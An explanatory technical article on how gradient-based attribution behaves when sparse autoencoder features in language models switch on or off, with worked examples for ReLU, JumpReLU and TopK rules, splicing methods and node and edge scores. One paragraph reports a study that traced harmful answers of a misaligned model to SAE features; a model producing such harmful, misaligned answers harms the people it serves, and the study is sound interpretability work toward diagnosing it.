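# Gradient attribution through sparse autoencoder features that switch on and off

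## What is being attributed when a model's output is attributed to sparse features?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such outputs from the computation inside the network. They commonly rewrite the network's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, as sums of a few "features" that a person can often name, such as "plural noun" or "words to do with nursing". Researchers then estimate how much each feature contributed to a given output, usually with gradients, because one gradient calculation covers every feature, whereas testing features directly requires running the model again for each one.

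### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For every token position a transformer carries a vector, the residual stream, from one layer to the next. Each layer reads the vector and adds two updates to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out normalisation:

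h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention update. Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have written to it. Later layers can access earlier layers' results only through the stream, so it is a natural place to look for those results. Researchers also decompose the outputs of attention and MLP blocks in the same way.

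The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for directions in the vector space instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x of the language model as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder first computes one number for each feature, the pre-activation:

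z = W_enc x + b_enc

A selection rule σ then turns the pre-activations into activations, f = σ(z), and sets most of them to exactly zero. A feature is active on a given input if its activation is above zero. Finally the decoder multiplies each activation f_i by that feature's fixed direction v_i and adds the results to a constant vector b. The sum is the reconstruction. It is never perfect, so the full account of x has one more term:

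x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε(x)

The error ε(x) is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. In the SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x, enough that the paper included separate error nodes in its circuits.

An SAE has many more features than x has coordinates, but only a handful are active at a time. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) worked with the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, where the stream has 2,304 numbers per token. Their SAEs had 16,384 features and were limited to an average of 20 active features per token. Training aims for both a small reconstruction error and few active features, but reducing one tends to increase the other.

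Marks and colleagues turned this decomposition into a tool for attribution with a simple observation. The equation for x is exact once it includes the error, so a researcher can put its right-hand side in place of x in the middle of the model's computation without changing the output. The activations f_i are now variables in that computation, and it makes sense to ask for the gradient of an output measure m with respect to each of them. By the chain rule,

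∂m/∂f_i = ∇_x m · v_i

that is, the sensitivity of m to a small push along the direction v_i.

This kind of attribution therefore assigns credit to f_i, the amount of a direction that a particular SAE has learned. The original model contains no variable f_i. A different SAE trained on the same layer could divide the same x among other features and produce different scores, and both sets of scores could be correct for their own decompositions.

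### Three selection rules

SAEs differ mainly in the rule that turns pre-activations into activations. Three are in common use:

ReLU(z) = z if z > 0, otherwise 0

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0, with a threshold θ > 0

TopK(z) = z if z is positive and among the k largest pre-activations, otherwise 0

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an SAE is applied to the residual stream at the end of the phrase "The teacher", and three of its features have positive pre-activations. Feature A responds to words for people, feature B to singular subjects, and feature C to medical professions. The phrase doesn't mention a medical profession, and feature C's pre-activation is small and due to noise.

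| Feature | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU, bias lowered by 1.0 | JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (word for a person) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B (singular subject) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C (medical profession) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets the noise through, so C counts as active. Training can remove C by lowering the encoder's bias, but this lowers A and B by the same amount, so their activations understate how strongly the features are present. The usual way of training ReLU SAEs makes this worse because it penalises the size of activations and so shrinks all of them. JumpReLU removes C and leaves A and B unchanged. It uses a threshold to decide whether a feature is present, separately from measuring how strong it is, whereas plain ReLU uses a single number for both. Each feature has its own threshold, learned in training.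 *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, used a similar toy model to explain the design.

TopK achieves much the same thing without a threshold. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it sets the number of active features directly and needs no penalty on the size of activations. It also removes weak activations, which made the features easier to interpret. Their formula keeps the k largest pre-activations, even if some are negative. Their code adds a ReLU, but they found this hardly matters because the k largest are almost always positive. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, includes the ReLU in its formula.

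TopK and JumpReLU differ in what determines whether a feature is active, which matters for attribution. A JumpReLU feature is active when its own pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold, whereas whether a TopK feature is active also depends on the pre-activations of other features. In the example, B stays active only while at most one other feature has a higher pre-activation.

A fourth type of SAE, BatchTopK, uses a form of TopK during training and JumpReLU afterwards. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, objected to giving every token the same number of features regardless of how much there is to describe. During training, their method pools the pre-activations of a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest, so some tokens end up with a single active feature and others with more than 80. This makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in the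 batch. To avoid that dependence after training, they switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive activation over a number of batches. Attribution on a trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore, in practice, attribution through JumpReLU with one threshold for all features.

The newer rules reconstruct activations better for a given number of active features, which is the usual basis for comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones. Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks, but they report that the plain ReLU SAE with its size penalty now serves mainly as a baseline. Both of Google's Gemma Scope collections use JumpReLU, as does the release for the Qwen3 models by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Millions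 of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE downloaded today will most likely use a threshold or a TopK rule.

### From features to effects

To say that a feature matters for an output, one needs a number that stands for the output. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with subject–verb agreement. After "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Their measure is

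m = log P("are") − log P("is")

which is zero when the two verbs are equally likely, negative when the model favours "is", and about 2.3 when "are" is ten times as likely.

The effect of a single node (a neuron, a feature, an error) on m can then come from an experiment. Run the model on the clean input, "The teacher", but set the node a to the value it takes on the other input, "The teachers", and let the rest of the computation run on from there. The change in m is the node's indirect effect:

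IE = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

When an input has no natural counterpart, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign.

Suppose that m is −2.0 on "The teacher" in the example above, and that feature B is inactive on "The teachers". Changing B from 1.2 to 0 raises m to −1.4, so the indirect effect of B is +0.6. Without the signal for a singular subject, the model favors "is" less strongly.

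This experiment takes a lot of compute because it needs one forward pass per node. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Sparse features require fewer passes, because a feature that is inactive on both inputs has no effect to measure. But with a prompt of 100 tokens and an SAE with 20 active features per token on each input, up to 40 features per position may need a test. That is about 4,000 forward passes for one layer and one pair of inputs, and researchers want averages over many pairs and many layers.

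Attribution patching replaces the experiments with an estimate. It takes the gradient of m at the clean run and multiplies it by the change in the node:

ÎE = ∇_a m (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, a straight-line extrapolation. For any number of nodes, the method needs only one forward pass on each of the two inputs to collect the values and one backward pass to collect the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges, the connections between nodes, also using two forward passes and one backward pass. For SAE features, the compute needed to find exact effects grows in proportion to the number of features, while the compute needed for the estimate stays constant (*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer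 Language Models*, 2024).

In the example, suppose each unit of B's activation lowers m by 0.5. The estimated effect of setting B to zero is −0.5 × (0 − 1.2) = +0.6, which is exact because m is linear in B's activation. If m instead varied as −0.25 f², where f is B's activation, the slope at 1.2 would be −0.6 and the estimate would be +0.72, twice the true effect of +0.36.

Errors from curvature like this are well known, and recent work tries to correct them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the estimate's error into a quadratic term, which takes one more derivative calculation, and a smaller remainder. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts in GPT-2, so measuring the right few components exactly could remove much of the error.

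How much an error matters also depends on what the estimate is used for. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter, by ranking all nodes by their estimated effect and then running the real experiment on those at the top. An overestimate then wastes some computing time. A large underestimate is worse, because the node never reaches the top of the list and nobody tests it. They describe two ways this can happen. In one, a pre-activation lies on a flat part of a nonlinear function in the clean run but beyond it in the patched run, so the local slope is close to zero even though the real change is large.

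In early tests on SAE features, Marks and colleagues found that estimates agreed well with exact effects outside the first layers of Pythia-70M, a very small model. But they had trained the SAEs in the older style, with a penalty on the size of activations and no threshold or TopK rule.

Suppose an intervention in an earlier layer lowers B's pre-activation from 1.2 to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged. Under plain ReLU, B's activation falls by 0.4. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.0, it falls by 1.2, to zero. Under TopK with k = 2, it also falls to zero, and C switches on at 0.9 even though its pre-activation did not change. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean run, where B was active and C was not. How reliable is its estimate when the intervention switches a feature on or off?

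## Why does the gradient vanish or fail to exist when a feature switches?

Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the clean run by the size of the intervention. This estimate is exact if the slope is constant between the clean and patched values. When a feature switches, the slope changes, and under JumpReLU and TopK the feature's activation also jumps, which the derivatives on either side of the switch do not capture.

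### ReLU: a kink without a jump

The derivative of ReLU(z) is 0 when the pre-activation z is below zero and 1 when it is above. At exactly zero, the slope from the left differs from the slope from the right, so no derivative exists, and software uses a conventional value, usually 0. The function itself is continuous, so the activation grows gradually from 0 as z rises above zero.

Even this mild irregularity can distort attribution scores. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, wanted to score the inputs of a neural network, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence. One common score was the gradient times the input. To show what can go wrong, they took a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10:

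y = ReLU(x − 10)

While x is below 10, the output and the score of x are both zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score of x is 10.1. The bias, treated as another input, gets a score of −10, and the two scores still add up to the output. But the score of x has jumped by about 10 while the output has risen by only 0.1.

Gradient times input is the same calculation as attribution patching with a patched value of zero, apart from the sign. For this unit, it predicts that lowering x from 10.1 to 0 lowers the output by 10.1. The true drop is 0.1, because the output is zero whenever x is 10 or less. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which replaces the slope with the ratio of the actual change in output to the change in input, here 0.1/10.1, and so gives x a score of 0.1. They noted that averaging the gradient between the two input values also solves the problem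 for this unit.

The error is large here only because the intervention is large. If x falls from 10.1 to 9.9, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.2 and the true drop is 0.1. With ReLU, the error in the predicted activation cannot exceed the change in the pre-activation, so small interventions produce small errors, but JumpReLU has no such limit.

### JumpReLU: a jump the size of the threshold

JumpReLU can be written as a product:

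JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

where H is the step function, equal to 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold θ the function is flat, so its derivative is 0. Above the threshold it equals z, so its derivative is 1. At the threshold the activation jumps from 0 to θ.

If the threshold is 1, a pre-activation of exactly 1 gives an activation of 0, while 1.1 gives 1.1, so the average slope between the two points is 11. The slope is 101 between 1 and 1.01, and 1,001 between 1 and 1.001. It grows without limit as the points move closer together, so no derivative exists at the threshold.

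Mathematicians can still write down a generalised derivative that accounts for the jump:

d/dz JumpReLU(z) = H(z − θ) + θ · δ(z − θ)

The symbol δ stands for the Dirac delta. A spike 0.01 wide and 100 high has an area of 1, and the delta is the limit of such a spike as it gets narrower and taller while its area stays at 1. It is zero everywhere except at a single point. Multiplying the delta by θ makes its area equal to the height of the jump. With a threshold of 1, as z goes from 0.8 to 1.4, the step contributes 0.4 (for the stretch from 1 to 1.4) and the delta contributes 1. The total, 1.4, is the actual change in the activation.

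A gradient computed at a single point leaves the delta out. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention these deltas when they describe JumpReLU, but in their code the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp would not help much. If the activation rose from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, its slope would be 100 on the ramp and still 0 or 1 everywhere else. Nearly every clean run would lie off the ramp and give the same estimate as before, and the rare run on the ramp would give one that is far too large.

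The derivative with respect to the threshold θ, which is also a parameter, is even less informative. If the pre-activation is fixed at 1.4, the activation is 1.4 for every θ below 1.4 and 0 for every other θ. The activation is constant on each side of the jump, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero wherever it exists, and training the threshold therefore requires a substitute derivative.

The same analysis applies to Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to measure its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two calculations share their weights up to a scaling factor, the result is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. It also notes that no gradient passes through the step function that decides whether a feature is active.

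### One feature switching another

The smallest useful example has one feature in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. The upstream feature has activation u = 2. The model's activation at the later layer is a single number, which depends on u:

x = 0.8 + 0.3u

The SAE at that layer has one feature, with pre-activation z = x, a threshold of 1 and a decoder direction of 1. At u = 2 the pre-activation is 1.4, so the downstream feature is active with activation 1.4.

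Setting u to 0 lowers the pre-activation to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activation changes by −1.4. The gradient at the clean run is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and u changes by −2, so the predicted change is −0.6.

The estimate is worse in the other direction. Suppose the clean run has u = 0 and the intervention sets u to 2. The feature is inactive in the clean run, so its derivative is 0 and the predicted change is 0, but the true change is +1.4. For the reverse intervention, from u = 2 to u = 0, the true change is −1.4 and the estimate captures less than half of it.

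With the same numbers under plain ReLU, the pre-activation stays positive throughout, so the activation changes by −0.6 in one direction and +0.6 in the other, exactly as the gradient predicts.

The estimate does not get gradually worse as the intervention grows. Starting from u = 2 under JumpReLU:

| u set to | Pre-activation | Activation | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
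| 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.60 |

The prediction is exact until u falls to two thirds, where the pre-activation reaches the threshold, and then its error jumps to about 1. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines a feature's margin as the distance its pre-activation must move, with all others held fixed, before the feature switches. Here the margin is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

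The size of the error depends on z₁, the pre-activation after the intervention. When a feature switches off, the gradient predicts an activation of z₁, but the true activation is 0, so the error is |z₁|, which is 0.8 in the example. This error is close to the full threshold when z₁ is just below it, shrinks to zero as z₁ falls to 0, and grows again as z₁ falls further. When a feature switches on, the gradient predicts an activation of 0, but the true activation is z₁, so the error always exceeds the threshold and has no upper limit.

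This second error does the most harm when the estimates serve as a first filter, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, because an upstream feature that matters only because it switches other features on can get a score of zero and be discarded.

### Why a rare point still matters

The inputs for which a pre-activation exactly equals its threshold form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing in it. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) describes this as the usual reply to worries about ReLU's kink. It also proves that the software that computes gradients is correct, in a precise sense, for nearly all the functions used in deep learning. The proof covers functions built from well-behaved pieces, such as the two straight lines that make up JumpReLU.

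The gradients in the example, 0.3 at u = 2 and 0 at u = 0, are both correct. The error comes from using them to predict what happens at a different point. A clean run will almost never start on a boundary, but an intervention can easily cross one, and any continuous path from u = 2 to u = 0 crosses the boundary at u = 2/3. The effect of crossing depends on the selection rule. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) note in *SplInterp*, an analysis of SAE geometry, that the reconstruction is discontinuous at these boundaries under JumpReLU and TopK but continuous under ReLU.

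### TopK: switching without moving

TopK has no fixed threshold, but its derivatives look much the same. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), an early paper on this kind of autoencoder, observes that once the k largest values are chosen, the rest of the computation is linear. Budd and colleagues write this as

f = P_S z

where S is the set of active features and P_S keeps their pre-activations and replaces all others with zero. Each possible set S has its own region of inputs, and within a region the SAE is a linear function plus a constant. With three features and k = 1 there are three possible sets. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M that Li studied have 32,768 features and k = 16, which allows about 8 × 10⁵⁸.

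Within a region, the derivative of a feature's activation with respect to its own pre-activation is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use this derivative in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* to calculate how features in one SAE affect features in another. The derivative with respect to any other feature's pre-activation is always 0. This would suggest that features don't influence each other, but under TopK they compete for a limited number of places.

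Take k = 1 and three features, P, Q and R, with pre-activations 1.4, 1.3 and 0.2. Only P is active. An intervention lowers P's pre-activation by 0.2 and leaves the others alone:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation before | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Activation before | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-activation after | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Activation after | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Activation predicted by the gradient | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

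P disappears and Q takes its place, but the gradient predicts only a slightly weaker P. The prediction is wrong by 1.2 for P and by 1.3 for Q, even though the intervention changed a single number by 0.2. The error, measured as a distance, is 93% as large as the true change, so the prediction is barely better than predicting no change.

Q switched on even though its pre-activation did not change, which cannot happen under ReLU or JumpReLU. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) classes ReLU as absolute activation and TopK as relative activation. P dropped out despite its positive pre-activation because other features ranked higher, which the paper calls "rank interference". Pre-activations can also change a lot without any feature switching, as would happen if all three in the example rose by 1.

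A TopK feature can switch off and back on during a single steady change. Suppose k = 2 and P stays at 1.0, while Q rises evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 and R falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5. At the start, P and R are active. Halfway through, Q and R are both at 1.5 and P is inactive. At the end, P and Q are active. Comparing only the endpoints would miss both of P's switches, because P is active at 1.0 in each.

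Predicting a switch under TopK therefore requires knowing how both the feature and the cutoff move. Li tested how much this matters on a pair of the Pythia-70M SAEs, using gradients to predict the downstream pre-activations after an intervention and then selecting the active features in two ways. Selecting the features whose predicted pre-activations exceeded the old cutoff gave a median error of 0.516, where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the k largest predicted pre-activations, which lets the cutoff move, gave a median error of 0.033.

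Two features are tied at the moment they trade places. If P falls to 1.3, it equals Q, and the rule has to break the tie. *AbsTopK* (2025) suggests keeping the feature with the smaller index. This determines which feature is kept at the tie, but it doesn't remove the jump. As P falls past Q, the SAE's reconstruction loses 1.3 times P's decoder direction and gains 1.3 times Q's. If the two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the reconstruction jumps by 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8, however small the intervention that causes the switch.

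Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, used the same function in image classifiers because of these jumps. Attackers usually follow the gradient to find a barely visible change to an image that will fool the classifier, and the jumps were meant to make the gradient useless for this. They contrast the function with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a group and is continuous because two tied values give the same output. TopK jumps at a tie because each value goes to the next layer with its own set of weights, so the output depends on which one is kept. They also found that the jumps grow as the share of active units shrinks, and SAEs keep that share extremely small. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers broke the defence with longer attacks and by averaging to get a better estimate of the gradient.

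Measurements on language models show that the derivative usually predicts a feature's response well but can miss a switch. Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP blocks in Pythia models. They varied one input feature at a time and recorded the response curve of a single output feature. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU and 2% had some other shape. When they lowered the input feature by 1, from a median activation of 2.5, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the failures, the derivative was close to zero but the change was large, typically because the input feature had started close to a jump and lowering it switched the output feature off.

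The 97.7% figure makes the problem look smaller than it is. Farnik and colleagues sampled only pairs in which both features were already active, so the count leaves out every output feature that switched on. They had also trained these SAEs with a penalty that makes the relations between features more linear than usual. Even at this low failure rate per pair, about half of all interventions would include at least one failure if there were 32 active output features and failures were independent. In the public TopK SAEs that Li tested, zeroing a single upstream feature changed which features were active in the next layer in most cases.

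## Where in an attribution calculation does the switching matter?

A feature switching on or off in a later SAE can distort an attribution score only if the calculation differentiates that SAE's encoder, which contains the selection rule. The language model itself has no features or thresholds, so its output changes continuously when an earlier activation changes. Scoring one feature's effect on another requires differentiating the encoder, but scoring a feature's effect on the output doesn't, provided that the researcher sets up the gradient correctly.

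We can show the difference by adding an output to the small example. As before, the upstream feature u determines the later activation, x = 0.8 + 0.3u, and the SAE at that layer has one feature, f, with a threshold of 1. Suppose the rest of the model computes the output measure m = 2x.

| | u = 2 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the model, x | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Activation of the downstream feature, f | 1.4 | 0 |
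| Error, x − f | 0 | 0.8 |
| Output measure, m | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Changing u from 2 to 0 lowers m by 1.2. The gradient of m with respect to u is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. This is exact even though f switches off. Feature f falls by 1.4, but the error rises by 0.8, so their sum falls by 0.6, the same amount as x.

### Splicing an SAE into the model

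Neural network software records each operation of the forward pass, then computes gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the record. It can return a gradient for a feature only if later recorded operations use that feature's activation. This is why Marks and colleagues replace x in the model with the features and the error.

The natural way to compute the error is to subtract the reconstruction, x̂, from x. The later layers then receive

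x̂ + (x − x̂)

and the gradient of every feature is zero. In the example at u = 2, raising f from 1.4 to 1.5 raises the reconstruction by 0.1 and lowers the error by 0.1, so the later layers still receive 1.4. The same cancellation happens for every feature in every SAE, however important the feature is.

Marks and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a number as usual in the forward pass but to treat it as a constant in the backward pass. With "sg" for stop-gradient, the later layers receive

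x̂ + sg(x − x̂)

Now the error stays fixed when f changes. Raising f by 0.1 raises m by 0.2, so the gradient of m with respect to f is 2, as it should be.

However, the stop-gradient causes a problem for features in earlier layers. The gradient has to pass through x to reach u, and because the error is now a constant, the only route left is through the SAE's encoder. At u = 0 the downstream feature is inactive, so the encoder's derivative is 0 and u gets a gradient of 0 instead of 0.6. Marks and colleagues had one SAE for the embeddings and three for each of Pythia-70M's six layers, so a gradient would have had to cross many encoders to reach an early feature.

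They solve this with a pass-through gradient. In the backward pass, they replace the gradient that comes out of the SAE with the one that arrived from the later layers. Since the SAE's reconstruction and its error add up to x, the result is exactly the gradient of the unmodified model.

Other researchers have spliced SAEs in differently. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared an ordinary version of GPT-2 Small with versions trained to withstand small hostile changes to their inputs. The splice in that study is

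x + x̂ − sg(x̂)

The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, and the features get the correct gradients. But the gradient has two routes back to earlier layers, one through x and one through the encoder, so earlier features would get too much gradient. This doesn't affect the scores in Elimadi's study, which uses one SAE per model and scores only that SAE's features. In a circuit with many SAEs, the excess would depend on which downstream features are active.

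Shu, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Input Activations*, 2025) leave out the error and pass only x̂ to the later layers. They describe the SAE's reconstruction as lossless, but no real SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, so their gradients are those of a slightly different model. In the example at u = 0, the later layers would receive 0 instead of 0.8.

The splices give the following gradients in the example. The correct values are 2, 0.6 and 0.6.

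| What the later layers receive | Gradient for f | Gradient for u, at u = 2 | Gradient for u, at u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x̂ + (x − x̂) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x̂ + sg(x − x̂) | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x̂ + sg(x − x̂), with pass-through gradient | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x + x̂ − sg(x̂) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| x̂ | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Attribution can also be done without splicing. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They first ran the model forwards and backwards without any SAEs and stored the activation and gradient at each layer. To get gradients from the middle of the network, they added a dummy input of zero to the residual stream at each layer and took the gradient with respect to it. They then encoded the stored activations with the SAEs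 and multiplied the stored gradients by the decoder directions. Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but did not use it. It gives the same feature gradients as their splice.

### Node scores contain the whole jump

A node score is the estimated effect of one feature on the output:

node score = (∇_x m · v_i) × (f_patch − f_clean)

The first factor, the feature's gradient, depends only on the model's gradient and a fixed decoder direction, so it is usually nonzero even when the feature is inactive.

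The second factor is the difference between the feature's activations on the two inputs, which the SAE computed in ordinary forward passes. If the feature switches between the inputs, the difference includes the full jump. In the example, suppose u is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the other. The node score of f is then 2 × (0 − 1.4) = −2.8. With the inputs swapped, f is inactive on the clean input, but its gradient is still 2 and its score is 2 × (1.4 − 0) = +2.8. Both scores are exact because m is linear in x.

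Neither factor involves the derivative of the encoder, so the formula is the same for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Competition between TopK features doesn't affect it either, because the intervention sets a feature's activation after the top k features have been selected. Zeroing one of them therefore doesn't cause another feature to be selected in its place.

The remaining error comes from curvature in the model, and jumps can add to it indirectly. A JumpReLU feature that switches always changes by more than its threshold, and a straight-line estimate tends to be less reliable over a longer distance. Marks and colleagues' estimates were less accurate in the first layers, where the scores were too small, so they averaged gradients along a path in their main experiments. They used ReLU SAEs, but the formula doesn't limit their finding to that type.

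Kharlapenko and colleagues tested attribution estimates on SAEs with jumps, which they had converted to JumpReLU after training. They disabled features one at a time and compared the real effects with the estimates. The correlation was fairly low in the first six of the model's 18 layers. For SAEs on attention outputs, and for the networks they used in place of MLP SAEs, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. They therefore searched for circuits only in layers 10 to 17. They suggest that the low correlation may be due to the quality of their SAEs, the difficulty of the task, and their practice of adding up effects over all tokens of the same type. Jumps in later encoders could not have affected these estimates, because the gradients came from a model without SAEs.

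Even imperfect node scores can identify important features well. Shu and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE, which also uses JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 9B. Their score is the gradient times the activation, which estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero, with the sign reversed. They took questions about short passages that the model had answered correctly, and set the ten highest-scoring features to zero at every token. The share of exactly correct answers fell to 51%. When they instead chose the ten features with the highest average activation, it fell only to 92%. Among the active features, only 18% of those in the top half by activation were also in the top half by score.

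Multiplying the gradient by the activation also changes what the attribution measures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that a large gradient alone identifies features that could cause an output if turned up, whereas the gradient times the change in activation identifies features that did contribute. An inactive feature often has a large gradient even though it contributed nothing.

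Their own score leaves out the encoder. It replaces the feature's activation with x · v_i, the extent to which x points along the decoder direction, and estimates what would happen if this took its average value. Their SAE had about two million features, far too many to test separately. When they looked for the causes of harmful answers in a misaligned model, they compared the 100 highest-scoring features with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. More of the highest-scoring features could steer a model towards or away from harmful answers.

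Switching can't affect this score, because the score involves no selection rule. But the score describes a direction in the model, and the corresponding SAE feature may be inactive. At u = 0 in the example, x · v is 0.8 while the feature's activation is 0. In a real SAE, x · v_i also includes contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with v_i.

### Edge scores pass through the encoder

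Node scores identify the important features but not how they influence one another. For this, Marks and colleagues also score edges. An edge runs from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, and its score estimates how much u affects the output by way of d:

edge score = ∇_d m × ∇_u d × (u_patch − u_clean)

The new factor is ∇_u d, the rate at which d responds to u. If both nodes are features, it breaks down further. A small increase in u adds some of u's decoder direction v_u to the earlier activation. The layers in between turn this into a change in the later activation, J v_u, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. The downstream encoder multiplies the change by its weights for d, written e_d, to get the change in d's pre-activation z_d. Finally the selection rule σ turns pre-activation into activation:

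∇_u d = σ′(z_d) × (e_d · J v_u)

Because σ′ is 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, an inactive downstream feature makes the edge score zero, however large the other factors are.

In the example, when u goes from 2 to 0, the score of the edge from u to f is 2 × 1 × 0.3 × (−2) = −1.2. When u goes from 0 to 2, the score is 2 × 0 × 0.3 × 2 = 0. In each case f actually changes by 1.4, which changes m by 2.8, so the first score captures less than half of the effect and the second captures none of it.

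A circuit diagram can therefore show two important features with no connection, even though only u switches f on. With u = 0 on the clean input and u = 2 on the other, both features have substantial node scores, +1.2 for u and +2.8 for f, but the edge between them scores zero.

Edges from one layer's residual stream to the next need a correction. The upstream feature can reach the downstream one directly along the stream, or through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting an influence twice, Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect routes. With w for an intermediate node, they replace ∇_u d with

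∇_u d − Σ_w ∇_w d × ∇_u w

If d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and one MLP feature accounts for 0.2 of this, the direct edge uses the remaining 0.3. Calculating this corrected score means differentiating through even more encoders, because ∇_u w contains the derivative of the encoder at w. That derivative is zero when w is inactive, so an inactive intermediate feature drops out of the sum even if the intervention would switch it on.

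Error nodes make edge scores harder to compute. A feature's activation is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every upstream node. An error is a vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. Computing its edge scores directly would take 512 backward passes, one for each coordinate, and then a sum weighted by how much each coordinate affects m.

Marks and colleagues instead weight the coordinates before differentiating them. They compute the weights, ∇_d m, with one backward pass and hold them constant. They then add up the weighted coordinates to get a single number, which they differentiate with a second backward pass. If an error had two coordinates with weights 3 and −1, they would differentiate 3d₁ − d₂ once instead of differentiating d₁ and d₂ separately. The result is the same because, with constant weights, the derivative of a weighted sum is the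 weighted sum of the derivatives. This saves computing time but doesn't affect the problem with inactive features.

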